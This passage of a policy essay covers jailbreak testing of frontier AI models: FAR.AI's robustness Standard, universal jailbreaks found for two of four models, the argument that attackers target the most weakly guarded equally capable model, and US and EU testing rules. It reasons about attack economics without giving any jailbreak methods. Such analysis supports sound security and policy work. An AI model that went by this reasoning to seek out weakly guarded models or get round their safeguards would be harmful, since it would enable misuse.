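Meeting the Standard isn't a good enough reason to release a very dangerous model. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but not those of the UK institute, and FAR.AI says that passing doesn't guarantee security. Failing is more informative, since it means cheap, public methods can break the model. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the Standard for the AI systems they buy, or use the results to decide which models need closer testing. Both seem sensible uses for a fairly cheap test. A contract would need to define words such as "reasonable"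 and "reliably" more firmly, though FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters of requests provides one definition.

### One weak model

An attacker doesn't have to use the model with the best safeguards. If several models are equally capable, and breaking each one costs c₁, c₂ and so on, the cost for an attacker who knows these prices is

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose two equally capable models cost $100 and $10,000 to break. If more testing raises the cost of breaking the second to $100,000, an attacker can still pay $100 to break the first. If the first model's developer raises its cost to $1,000, the attacker has to pay ten times as much, even though this improvement is much smaller in dollars.

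Attackers who don't know which model is weakest can find out by trying several. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two of the four models it compared in July. Someone who tried those four in random order would have a one-in-two chance of starting with a vulnerable model and a five-in-six chance of reaching one by the second try. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that trying several models gives security staff more chances to notice the attacker. But each developer sees only the attempts on its own models, unless developers share what they find. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members to share such information, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper want the members to publish how much they use the agreement.

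The argument depends on the models being equally capable. The model underlying Fable 5 was far better at building exploits than Opus 4.8. An attacker who needed that ability couldn't switch to an older model, so Fable 5's safeguards were useful. They become much less useful once a weakly guarded model can do the same work, especially if its developer publishes the weights.

Strong safeguards on a leading model therefore mainly delay misuse. The value of this delay depends on how long the model's lead lasts and on what defenders do in the meantime, such as repairing the flaws they find with early access. Testing one developer's model can lengthen the delay, but it can't make up for weak safeguards on other models.

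### What the rules require

Regulation could set a minimum for all developers, but neither the United States nor the European Union has yet set one for jailbreaks.

In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but in October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the government had created a licensing system in practice. Its examples include the export controls on Fable 5 and a limited initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

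Besides giving government testers early access to the model, Anthropic has promised to let them try its safeguards, assign technical staff to work with them, and share repaired safeguards for independent testing. These commitments are useful because a test of what a model can do doesn't show how easily someone can jailbreak it. But they are voluntary and apply only to Anthropic. In Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for the order to make testing mandatory for four kinds of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge how well the early testing works.

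The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks they find, and report serious incidents. By default, this category includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

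The Act doesn't specify how many hours testers must spend, what success rate is too high or how quickly a developer must fix a jailbreak. A jailbreak that nobody has used to cause serious harm generally doesn't count as a serious incident. A voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act calls for safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaking, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. A developer could therefore document its testing carefully, find a universal jailbreak and still argue that it had reduced the risk enough to release the model.

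Neither set of rules requires developers to run a standing bounty, accept jailbreak reports from the public or publish how long testers took to break a model. The EU's rules are better suited to the weakest-model problem because they apply to any developer that puts a sufficiently powerful model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Commission could use them to press a developer to improve poor safeguards, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.
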